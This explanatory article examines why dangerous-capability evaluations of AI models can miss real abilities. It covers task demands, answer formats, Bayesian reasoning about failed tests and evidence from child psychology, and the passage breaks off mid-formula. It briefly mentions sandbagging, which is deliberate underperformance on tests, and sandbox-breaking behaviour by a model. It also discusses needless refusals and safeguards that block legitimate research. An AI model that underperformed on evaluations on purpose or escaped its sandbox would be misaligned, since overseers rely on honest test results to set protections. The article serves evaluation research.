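# How Task Format, Memory and Coordination Demands Cause False Negatives in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

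## What a low score on a dangerous-capability test can mean

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a new system, and outside bodies such as the British government's AI Security Institute run their own. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, treats a capability as dangerous when it weakens some obstacle on a credible path to harm, so an impressive result does not by itself show danger. Evaluators should compare what a particular actor can achieve with the system to what the same actor can achieve with existing tools. They therefore need a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause the harm, with what resources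 and by what steps.

The *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account at once. To act on a computer rather than only answer questions, a model needs a *scaffold*, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness and treat the model and harness together as the agent. *Elicitation* is getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, larger budgets or further training.

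### Two tests and the decisions that follow

CVE Rediscovery is a test of hacking-related skill from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A model's score is the share it finds of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that other people had already found and published. In November 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

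DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is an example from biology. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. The test measures whether a model can design fragments that would pass this screening and still assemble into a disease-causing virus. An automatic grader checks the designs for ten pathogens against five criteria. Anthropic ran the test on Claude Mythos 5.1 and reported the result in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. To reach the lower level of concern Anthropic had set, a model must meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens with at least one method. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen.

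Anthropic put little weight on the low score of one out of ten. The grader could reject some designs that might work and pass others that would never yield a functioning virus. Tests of this sort can produce a *false negative*, which indicates that a system lacks an ability it has, or a *false positive*, which indicates that it has an ability it lacks. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a clear false positive in medical imaging, where a system that seemed to recognise malignant skin tumours was relying in part on the rulers that appeared more often in photographs of them.

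Developers tie a model's protections to its results on these tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, judged its risk in this area no greater than that of the earlier Mythos 5, and therefore gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

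Strong results give developers reason to restrict a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms because of its "powerful capabilities". Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the less restricted form.

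The judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is based mostly on what the model failed to do. Experts who worked through weapons scenarios with it reported that it rarely produced ideas they considered new, extended weak plans instead of challenging them, and misjudged how much technical detail an experiment needs. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably does not cross the threshold, but objects that the finding depends on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. Two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while the third gave it 0 out of 4. All three rated the same model, so the difference must have come from their scenarios, their way of using it or their standards.

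### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long had terms for this problem. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, published by Noam Chomsky in 1965, distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of the language in concrete situations. Performance would match competence only in an ideal speaker, free of memory limits, distraction and slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and linguists have to infer the speaker's knowledge from it.

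*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, using two cases from psychology with opposite outcomes. In the first, babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may simply have poor control of their hands. To test infants without relying on hand control, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated unsupported. The infants stared measurably longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, which indicated that they knew about gravity and that their clumsiness had hidden this knowledge.

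The other case is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees that grow up near English speakers do not start to speak, but they may lack only the right vocal tract. To test this, researchers placed Nim with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he failed even without having to speak, it became safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. This failure had looked the same as the one in the first case until researchers ran the better test.

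van Duijn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. Success on one test does not establish a capacity, and failure on one does not prove its absence, since the result can depend on the prompt format, the length of the text and the form that the answer must take.

The linguistic distinction between competence and performance applies only loosely to these tests. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, points out that many human lapses have temporary causes that an experimenter can control, and that a model's low score due to a poor testing method is not quite what Chomskyan linguists meant by a gap between the two. On this view, a closer parallel would be a model whose output does not always reflect what it represents internally. The looser sense is enough for a safety test, where competence means what a system can do under conditions a real user could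 create, and performance means what it did under the test conditions.

### Three causes of a low score

A model may score low because it lacks the ability being tested (the target ability). It may also score low because of a *task demand*, which is something else the task requires, such as memory, a set answer format or control of an interface. Or the model may not have tried, either because it openly refused or because it *sandbagged*, meaning it deliberately underperformed.

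Refusals affected several of the biology tests on Mythos 5.1. Safety training makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal earns no marks however capable the model is. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, which lacked the safeguards against harmful requests. That snapshot still sometimes refused or underperformed, and Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses that counted as evidence against CB-2 were somewhat more pronounced in it than in the final model. The company saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence.

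The same tests give some idea of how to tell a failure caused by a missing ability from one caused by the demands of the task. Better scaffolds and prompts partly fixed the failures Anthropic had listed, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". Those remaining gaps resemble the case of Nim more than that of the infants, though this depends on how hard and how well the testers tried.

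In other cases, the cause of a low score is harder to identify. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a later exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on hard scientific problems. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant operational trouble, which Anthropic said was not necessarily due to the model's capability but to particular product interfaces and the use of tools. The feasibility scores alone cannot separate limits in the model's capability from problems with interfaces and tool use.

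Budgets can also act as a task demand. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and one million tokens to analyse a set of RNA sequences and design better ones. The outside reviewers estimated that the human comparison group had two to ten times the resources, and were concerned that the model could have done better with more.

Even the form of a question can affect the score. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, and then offers them London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the open question will pass the multiple-choice one with no change in their knowledge of geography. The open question can therefore miss partial knowledge, though people can also pass the multiple-choice one by eliminating wrong answers. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that extra demands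 like those of the open question can mask models' abilities. The demand gap is the difference between scores on low-demand and high-demand tests of the same ability.

Whether a task demand is incidental depends on the threat model, and removing one can be a mistake. An attacker would never face a clumsy answer format, but one trying to make a pathogen would have to do laboratory work. CSIS notes that AI guidance cannot yet replace the biological materials and physical experiments this requires. A test that leaves out laboratory work may be a fair test of knowledge, but a high score on it would overstate how close a novice is to a weapon.

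### How much a failed test should reassure

Suppose that, before a test, an evaluator puts the probability that a model has some dangerous ability at 30%. Suppose also that 5% of models without the ability pass anyway, which is the false-positive rate. What a failure means then depends on the detection rate, the share of capable models that pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

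P(capable, given a fail) = P(capable) × P(fail, if capable) ÷ [P(capable) × P(fail, if capable) + P(not capable) × P(fail, if not capable)]

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 300 have the ability and 700 lack it. Of the 700, 95% fail the test, or 665 models. If the test detects 60% of the capable models, the other 120 also fail, so about 15% of the 785 models that fail have the ability. If it detects 90% of the capable models, only 30 of them fail, which is about 4% of 695 failures.

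| Detection rate | Capable models that fail | Other models that fail | Chance that a failed model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 665 | about 15% |
| 90% | 30 | 665 | about 4% |

In the worst case, only 5% of capable models pass the test, the same rate as models without the ability. A failure then leaves the probability that a model has the ability unchanged at 30%.

The false-positive rate has little effect on the probability that a model that fails the test is capable. Even if the 60% test had no false positives, that probability would still be about 15%. Making a test harder to pass by luck therefore makes a failure only slightly more reassuring, and if the change also makes capable models fail more often, a failure becomes less reassuring. Task demands also make a failure less reassuring, because they lower the detection rate.

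If two independent tests each have a 60% detection rate, failures on both would lower the probability that the model has the capability to about 7%. But if both tests require the same awkward answer format, a capable model that fails one will tend to fail the other, and the second failure may add almost no evidence. The probability also depends on the evaluator's initial estimate. An evaluator who starts at 70%, perhaps because the new model does better at every related task, is still at about 50% after a failure on one test with a 60% detection rate.

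These figures are illustrative. To measure a detection rate, evaluators would need models they already know to be capable, and they seldom have them. Ability also comes in degrees, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't show.

### What each error costs

Scientists who study what machines can do can make two kinds of error, and either one leads to a mistaken claim that later experiments can correct. The familiar worry is the false positive, where researchers too readily attribute human-like abilities to a system. Van Duijn and colleagues also describe the opposite error, where researchers dismiss a capacity because a machine does not achieve it in a recognisably human way. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes the related argument that researchers have examined the performance of artificial systems sceptically but have rarely looked as hard at human performance, so they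 compare machines with an inflated picture of human competence.

Errors in a decision about release harm other people. After a false negative, a developer may release a model with safeguards too weak for its capabilities, and someone may use it to cause harm that later testing can't undo. People with harmless purposes lose a valuable tool when the error is a false positive. Help Net Security reports, for example, that Fable's safeguards block most biology research tasks, not only requests about weapons.

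In the Bayes example, someone who wanted to minimize expected harm would restrict the model after a failure on the 60% test if a missed danger were more than about five and a half times as bad as a needless restriction. After a failure on the 90% test, the threshold would be about 22 times. No capability test can measure how much worse a missed danger is than a needless restriction, and people who accept the same score can disagree about it.

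Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but was not convinced that this way of testing would give warning before someone works out how to get around the models' weaknesses. He also wanted to know what score would have triggered the threshold.

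## How an incidental task demand lowers a score

Developmental psychologists have debated for decades how much task demands hide what young children know, since babies and toddlers cannot follow complicated instructions or explain their answers. Their experiments show how much a small demand can lower a score, and how a test without that demand can overstate what children know.

### Infants and hidden objects

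The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies younger than about nine months don't search for a toy after watching someone cover it with a cloth, even though they can lift a cloth and can grasp a toy. Piaget concluded that they lack *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Other researchers suspected that the babies knew the toy was there but could not yet combine two actions into a plan.

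*Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) used a task that required no reaching. Twelve infants of about four and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. An experimenter then placed a box behind the screen. Sometimes the screen rose, hid the box and stopped where it would have touched it. At other times an experimenter secretly lowered the box out of the way, and the screen carried on down to the floor. The infants looked longer at this seemingly impossible event. Twelve others saw the same two movements with no box and looked equally at both, so a simple preference for the larger swing does not explain the result.

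Diamond and Lee (2000), in *Inability of Five-Month-Old Infants to Retrieve a Contiguous Object*, varied the physical demand of a task in small steps. Five-month-olds can pick up an object that stands alone but often fail to take it off a slightly larger one. Piaget thought they did not understand that two touching objects are still separate. Diamond and Lee suspected that the infants' hands were touching the edge of the lower object, which triggers a grasping reflex. Three of their sixteen trials used the same two objects and changed only the upper one's position. Infants retrieved it 92% of the time when it stuck out over the front of the base, 17% when it sat in the centre, and 0% when it stuck out over the back.

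When a clumsy reach was unlikely to touch the base, the younger infants succeeded on 95% of trials and the seven-month-olds on 97%. When a clumsy reach probably would touch it, the younger infants' success rate fell to 31%, while the seven-month-olds' stayed at 97%. One prediction was that moving a small, thin object from the edge of a large base to the middle would help the younger infants. The move removed one demand but did not help, because the object turned out to be too narrow for them to pick up.

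Clumsiness does not fully explain why babies ignore hidden toys. In *The Effects of Graded Occlusion on Manual Search and Visual Attention*, Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) had 36 infants aged five to eight months reach for toys behind curtains. Pushing a curtain aside takes the same movement whatever the fabric, yet the infants retrieved more toys from behind transparent netting than from behind opaque cloth. According to Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, researchers eventually reached a compromise view that young infants can remember a hidden object and can plan a two-step action, but cannot do both at once. This view fits the curtain result, since infants do not need to remember a toy they can still see. It fits less well with a later experiment by Shinskey (2002), in which six-month-olds searched less for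 hidden objects than for visible ones even though reaching them took little or no planning.

### Toddlers and false beliefs

There is a similar dispute about the *false-belief test*. In the usual version, a child hears that Sally puts a marble in one container and leaves, and that Anne then moves it to another. The experimenter asks where Sally will look. Children from about the age of four point to the original container, while younger children tend to point to where the marble is now. The younger children may not understand that Sally can believe something untrue, or they may understand but be unable to suppress an urge to point at the marble when asked the question.

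Setoh and colleagues reduced two demands at once for toddlers aged about two and a half. Their story used an apple instead of a marble, and the girl's brother took it away altogether, so the children had no current location to point to. The experimenters also added two practice questions that each had the child point to one of two pictures. With both changes, 25 of 32 toddlers (78%) pointed to the container where the girl falsely believed her apple was.

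Small changes undid this result. When each practice question came with only one picture, 19 of 32 toddlers (59%) answered correctly, which is not significantly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. When the experimenters kept the full practice but had the brother move the apple to the other container, only 7 of 32 (22%) answered correctly, well below chance. A task demand can therefore pull subjects towards a particular wrong answer as well as add random errors.

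Setoh and colleagues attribute the pattern to the task's total load. A toddler may manage each part alone and still fail when the parts are combined. Their figures leave out 24 children who never pointed in a practice trial or in the test, so the 78% describes toddlers who could already point at pictures on request.

### What a low-demand test may measure instead

Sceptics reply that an easier test may measure something simpler than the ability. Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017), in *Can processing demands explain toddlers’ performance in false-belief tasks?*, pointed out that children of three and under had scored at chance on earlier versions in which the object also disappeared from the story. A rise from 22% to 50% need not mean that children understand what Sally believes, because a child who has no idea what she believes but has lost the urge to point at the marble would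 also score 50%.

In *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl*, Priewasser, Fowles and colleagues (2019) checked for guessing in another supposedly easier version of the false-belief test, which children act out with toy figures. They gave 73 children the standard test, the toy version and a toy version in which the character's belief was true. Unlike children who guess, children who understand beliefs should answer differently when the belief is true. Children showed no earlier competence on the toy version than on the standard test.

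The evidence from where toddlers look has been harder to replicate. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds look in advance to the place where a person with a false belief is about to reach. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, twice failed to reproduce this, with 48 and then 78 children. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers with the original materials, and their team included two of the original researchers. Only about half of the toddlers looked to the place where the person was about to act, and the team found no evidence that they were anticipating the action. If toddlers do not anticipate actions in this setting, their gaze cannot reveal what they think the person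 believes, so the failed replication is stronger evidence against the test than against toddlers' understanding of false beliefs.

A larger project tested a simpler distinction, between a person who knows where something is and one who does not. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report that 703 adults showed the difference in where they looked, but 521 toddlers did not show it as predicted. The researchers leave open whether the toddlers' result reflects a limit in competence or in performance. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), reviewing a decade of such collaborations in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, conclude that larger samples alone cannot settle what looking measures. A long look may mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

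Diamond and Lee's experiment holds up better against this criticism because the infants had to get the object to succeed in every trial, even when the researchers made the reach easier. Looking tests accept a glance in place of a correct action, which leaves more room for argument about what the subject knows.

### Multiplying the components

The simplest model of a task demand assumes that success needs every component of the task to go right. If the components succeed or fail independently, the success rate is the product of their separate rates:

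P(success) = P(target ability) × P(memory) × P(interface)

Suppose an AI model applies the target ability correctly in 90% of attempts, remembers what it needs in 60% and operates the interface correctly in 50%. If these are independent, it will succeed in 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27, or 27%, of attempts. Removing the memory demand would raise the score to 45%, and removing the interface demand as well would raise it to 90%, with no change in the target ability.

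| Version of the test | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All demands present | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 27% |
| No memory demand | 0.9 × 0.5 | 45% |
| No interface demand | 0.9 × 0.6 | 54% |
| Neither demand | 0.9 | 90% |

Another model might have rates of 30% for the target ability, 90% for memory and 100% for the interface. It would also score 27% on the full test, but only 30% with both demands removed. The full test score does not distinguish the two models. Demands that each seem trivial can also lower a score substantially when combined. A task with ten components that each succeed 95% of the time has a success rate of about 60%.

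Real components are rarely independent. With rates of 90%, 60% and 50%, the true success rate could be anything from 0% to 50%. It is 50% if the failures overlap as much as possible, so that every attempt with working controls also succeeds on the other two components. It is 0% if no attempt fails in more than one way, because the failure rates of 10%, 40% and 50% add up to 100%. Overlap is likely when the same items are hard in several ways, as when a longer task strains both memory and control of the interface. The success rate will then be higher than the product of the three rates.

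Components can also compete for a limited resource, as Setoh and colleagues think they do in toddlers. Rates measured separately then overestimate performance on the full task, because memory that works 60% of the time on its own may work less often while the model is also handling the controls. An evaluator who tests each component alone could predict a score of 27% and observe 10%, even when the model has the target ability.

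The product also assumes that an attempt fails whenever one component fails. On a test with two possible answers, a model that guessed whenever something went wrong would score about 64% instead of 27%. A model that can retry, or write notes to make up for a poor memory, may also score higher than the product. The toddlers who scored 22% did worse than the product and random guessing could together produce, because their failures led them to the wrong container instead of a random one.

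### The demand gap in language models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied the idea from child psychology to AI. They predicted that a task demand would lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores, just as an awkward reach had hurt younger infants more than older ones in Diamond and Lee's work. In the product model, the loss shrinks as ability rises only if stronger models are also better at handling the demand. If a demand halved every model's score, a model with 40% ability would lose 20 points and one with 80% ability would lose 40.

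The researchers compared high-demand and low-demand tests in two ways, each on two kinds of problem. In the first comparison, the high-demand test required a model to produce an answer, while the low-demand test required it only to give the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In the second, the researchers either asked the model a question about language, which was the high-demand test, or measured the probabilities it gave to words and sentences.

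| Problem | High-demand test | Low-demand test | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns of digits (analogical reasoning) | Write the missing digits | Rank a set of answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Trick questions (reflective reasoning) | Write the answer | Rank the correct and the tempting answer | Same trend, not statistically significant |
| Last word of a passage | Answer a question about the next word | Read off the word's probability | Yes (p = 0.005) |
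| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | State which is more correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

The trick questions resemble this one: "A chair and a coat cost $13 together. The chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much does the coat cost?" The tempting answer is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. Larger models did not do better on these questions because they were strongly biased toward the tempting answer.

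Hu and Frank tested 13 openly available models from five families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. For three of the four problems, they measured the gap in *log odds*, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as one from 90% to about 93%, so the gap doesn't shrink merely because good models score close to 100%. For word prediction, they measured the gap as the difference in the logarithm of the word's probability.

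One model, OLMo 7B, was also tested at ten stages of its training on the digit patterns and the word prediction. On both tasks, the low-demand test showed the ability earlier, and the gap between the low-demand and high-demand tests changed significantly as training went on (p = 0.008 for the digits and p < 0.0001 for the words).

The evidence is good but uneven. The grammar result is only just significant at the 5% level. In the Pythia family, the gap mostly did not shrink, which Hu and Frank suspect is because its developers trained it on far less data. They also used a single wording for each question about language and concede that their idea of a task demand is informal. They cite other researchers who found that choosing an answer can be harder than producing one, possibly because those researchers had designed the wrong options to be hard to reject.

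As the gap between ability and score shrinks in larger models, scores can rise much faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Suppose a small model shows the target ability 80% of the time and copes with an added demand 30% of the time, while its successor manages 90% on both. The score on a test that requires both jumps from 24% to 81%, although the ability has risen by only ten points. Hu and Frank similarly argue that when an ability seems to emerge suddenly as models grow, the scale at which researchers first see it depends partly on how they test for it. A series of low scores on a dangerous-capability test may therefore give little warning that the next model will score much higher.

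Hu and Frank ran their tests in March 2024 on base models that are now old and had not been trained to follow instructions. They could not include closed commercial models because their method needs the probabilities of individual tokens. Current models can easily answer 1 or 2 when asked, but later work suggests that task demands still affect scores in other ways. Van Duijn and colleagues cite research from 2026 on base models that cannot answer a false-belief test in the required format but may still show the competence in their probabilities. They also describe a code-breaking task on which GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason at length before answering do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the message is. Evaluators have also moved on to harder tests with new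 demands, such as the product interfaces that caused trouble for the teams using Mythos 5.2.

### Auxiliary oversight

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) call the mistake of ignoring incidental task demands *auxiliary oversight*. People make this mistake when they assume that a model's failure on a test of some competence always shows that the model lacks it. Millière and Rathkopf consider this a bias because researchers routinely look for hidden causes when a person fails a test, but seldom when a model does.

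Millière and Rathkopf name at least three kinds of auxiliary factor, of which task demands are the most familiar. To count as a task demand, a feature of the test must lower the score and be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. One study found that people beat language models at tracking grammar through deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as the people or better.

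Researchers can disagree about whether a task demand is part of the ability being tested. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool. People have to keep count too, though they can look back at the alphabet. Whether one accepts Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion depends on whether one considers keeping count part of the reasoning.

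A limit on how much computation a model performs before it answers can also lower its score. In one experimental system, a model filled a gap in a sentence wrongly after a few internal steps but correctly after more, although neither the question nor the model's training had changed.

The remaining kind is *mechanistic interference*, in which one process inside the network disrupts another that would have given the right answer. Researchers found this in a network that had learned a general method for a type of addition but still made errors because of answers it had memorised earlier. Further training removed the memorised answers, and the score rose. The clearest examples come from networks trained only on that task, so it is unclear how often interference explains a large model's failures. An evaluator can simplify a format or allow more computation, but would probably have to retrain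 the model or alter its internal workings to remove interference.

### Whether a model has a competence to hide

All of this assumes that a language model has competences distinct from its performance. The strongest objection is that this distinction comes from human psychology, where memory, attention and reasoning are partly separate faculties and a weakness in one can hold back another. A language model presumably has no such faculties, so saying that its reasoning was sound but its memory failed might not describe anything real inside the network.

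Millière and Rathkopf reply that their argument does not depend on models having faculties. Any explanation of how a system works picks out a few causes and assumes that the others won't interfere. An auxiliary factor is one of those other causes when it does interfere. The *reversal curse*, which van Duijn and colleagues describe, fits this reply. Models that learn in training who a celebrity's parent is often cannot name the celebrity when given the parent, but they reverse the relation easily when the facts are in the prompt. The difficulty lies in how training stored the fact. Researchers can separate that from the ability to reverse a relation without supposing that the model has a faculty for either.

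However, the objection has a stronger form. Researchers have found models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to apply it, in ways that no person who could define it would. We can usually blame carelessness when a person explains a rhyme scheme correctly but writes a bad poem, but we have no such grounds with a model. Someone determined to believe in a hidden competence could always find an auxiliary factor to blame.

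This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a false negative. They should be able to name the demand and show that the model succeeds once it is removed. An evaluator does not also have to settle whether the model understands anything. John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols never amounts to understanding would apply equally to a model with a perfect score. If an attacker can get a working plan from a model by reformatting a request, the plan is dangerous whether or not the model understood it.

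## Answer formats and instructions

Evaluators can test the same knowledge with a multiple-choice question, an open question or a sentence to complete. They can mark the reply themselves or have a program or another model do it. Each choice can change the score.

### Reading a probability or asking a question

Hu and Frank compared asking a model about language with measuring the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. To measure whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, researchers can enter "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether "are" is more probable than "is". They could instead quote the same words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next, but the model would then have to answer a question about language as well as apply the rule.

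Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, drew this contrast earlier. They compared the direct readout with three styles of question on six models, including three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words, judge whether a sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences.

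Reading a model's probabilities directly nearly always worked as well as asking it questions, or better. The two methods also agreed less as the task moved further from predicting the next word. Among models that beat chance, accuracy on the grammar questions rose when the prompt showed a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence together instead of one at a time. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer such questions is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Worked examples might have narrowed the gap between the two methods, but the study didn't include any in its prompts.

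Whether a model's token probabilities are a fair test of a dangerous ability depends on the threat model. Someone using a chatbot usually cannot see the probabilities, so knowledge that appears only in them may be of little use to that person. Someone who has downloaded the model can read the probabilities, or train the model further until it states what it knows. Outside evaluators often have no more access than a chatbot user. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in one of its GPT-3.5 models.

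### The wording of a prompt

Probability readouts also depend on wording. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 openly available models from six families on 192 versions of false-belief stories, 16 for each of 12 stories. In half of the versions, the main character saw someone move the object, so the character's belief was true. Each version ended with an incomplete sentence such as "John thinks the wine is in the..." or "John goes to get the wine from the...", and the model's answer was whichever location it gave the higher probability. The order in which the two locations were mentioned also varied, so a model could not succeed just by picking the first or last one.

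The change of verb moved scores in opposite directions. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a model with published training data, at the end of its initial training:

| Character's belief | "thinks" | "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|
| False | 94% | 54% |
| True | 19% | 90% |

An evaluator who used only false-belief stories with "thinks" would conclude that the model tracks beliefs almost perfectly. The 19% means that the model usually chose the object's old location even though the character had watched the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people tend to write "thinks" when a belief differs from the facts, and that models learn to expect a mismatch. To test this, they isolated how the verb changed a smaller OLMo 2 model's internal activity, then added that change to the model's activity on the "goes to get" stories. Accuracy rose when the belief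 was false and fell when it was true.

Models trained to follow instructions did somewhat better than base models on false-belief stories with "goes to get", while training for reasoning made the weakness on these stories worse. However, the readout came straight after the story, so the reasoning models had no chance to write out their reasoning first.

General instructions also matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models from early 2026 for social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. These are safety properties, and the study measured no dangerous capabilities. Gringras only proposes extending the method to areas such as biological weapons and hacking.

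One of the tests, BBQ, consists of short passages with questions that invite a stereotyped answer. Some passages contain the answer, and for the others the correct reply is "cannot tell". When Gringras added steps with forceful instructions to check for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 to 22 percentage points. Most of the loss came from passages that contained the answer, where the share of "cannot tell" replies rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Adding the same number of steps with milder instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs, in all six models. A cautious instruction in a dangerous-capability test could likewise hide knowledge that the model would use under another prompt.

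### Multiple choice and free answers

Gringras also gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and free-answer form. The differences in the table were calculated from unrounded figures, and a higher score is better throughout.

| What the questions test | Multiple choice | Free answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
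| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The model most resistant to sycophancy also depended on the format, with GPT-5.2 first in multiple choice (57.1%) and Claude Opus 4.6 first in free answers (75.0%). One possible reason for the overall gap is that a multiple-choice question shows the model the agreeable answer, though the experiment did not test this.

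The general-knowledge questions come closest to a capability test, and all five models did better on them when given options to choose from. Part of that gap arose because three of the 50 questions referred to options that the free-answer version no longer showed. Without those three, the advantage in the models' direct answers fell from 8.8 points to 6.0. A program picked out the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while another AI model judged the free answers, so the table shows the combined effect of format and marking. Gringras found no sign that the judge was too lenient, but no human re-marked the free answers.

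Other researchers whom Gringras cites found a larger average drop, about 25 points, from multiple choice to free answers. They also found that models often answer by ruling out bad options, and that the options in many well-known tests reveal much of the answer.

### When a scaffold drops the options

A scaffold can change the format without the evaluator noticing. In the main part of the study, Gringras compared direct answers with three scaffolds across 60,112 scored replies. One let the model use simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its draft. These two each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, had the model split a question into smaller ones, answer them separately and combine the results. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

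Map-reduce lost answer options when it split questions into smaller ones. Gringras traced 150 questions, half of which still had visible answer options when the model split them. Options appeared in 0 of 150 smaller questions in the first position, 3 of 148 in the second and 5 of 125 in the third. The final step received the original question and its options again, but almost all the answers it combined were to questions without options.

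Gringras tested how much the missing options mattered by putting them back into every smaller question, with a note to consider them. Opus 4.6 then gave 186 good answers out of 200, compared with 189 when asked directly and 157 with the original map-reduce. For four of the five models tested, the change recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss. It recovered nothing for Llama 4, so missing options cannot be the whole explanation. Opus 4.6 had helped build the testing software, but map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when Gringras left that model out.

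### What this means for biology tests

Many tests of dangerous biological knowledge use multiple choice because it is easy to mark. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities, includes a knowledge test of 3,773 biology and chemistry questions with four options each. Jin and colleagues describe a model's score on this test as an upper bound on what it could recall in an open answer without help.

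Guessing is one reason. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is:

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

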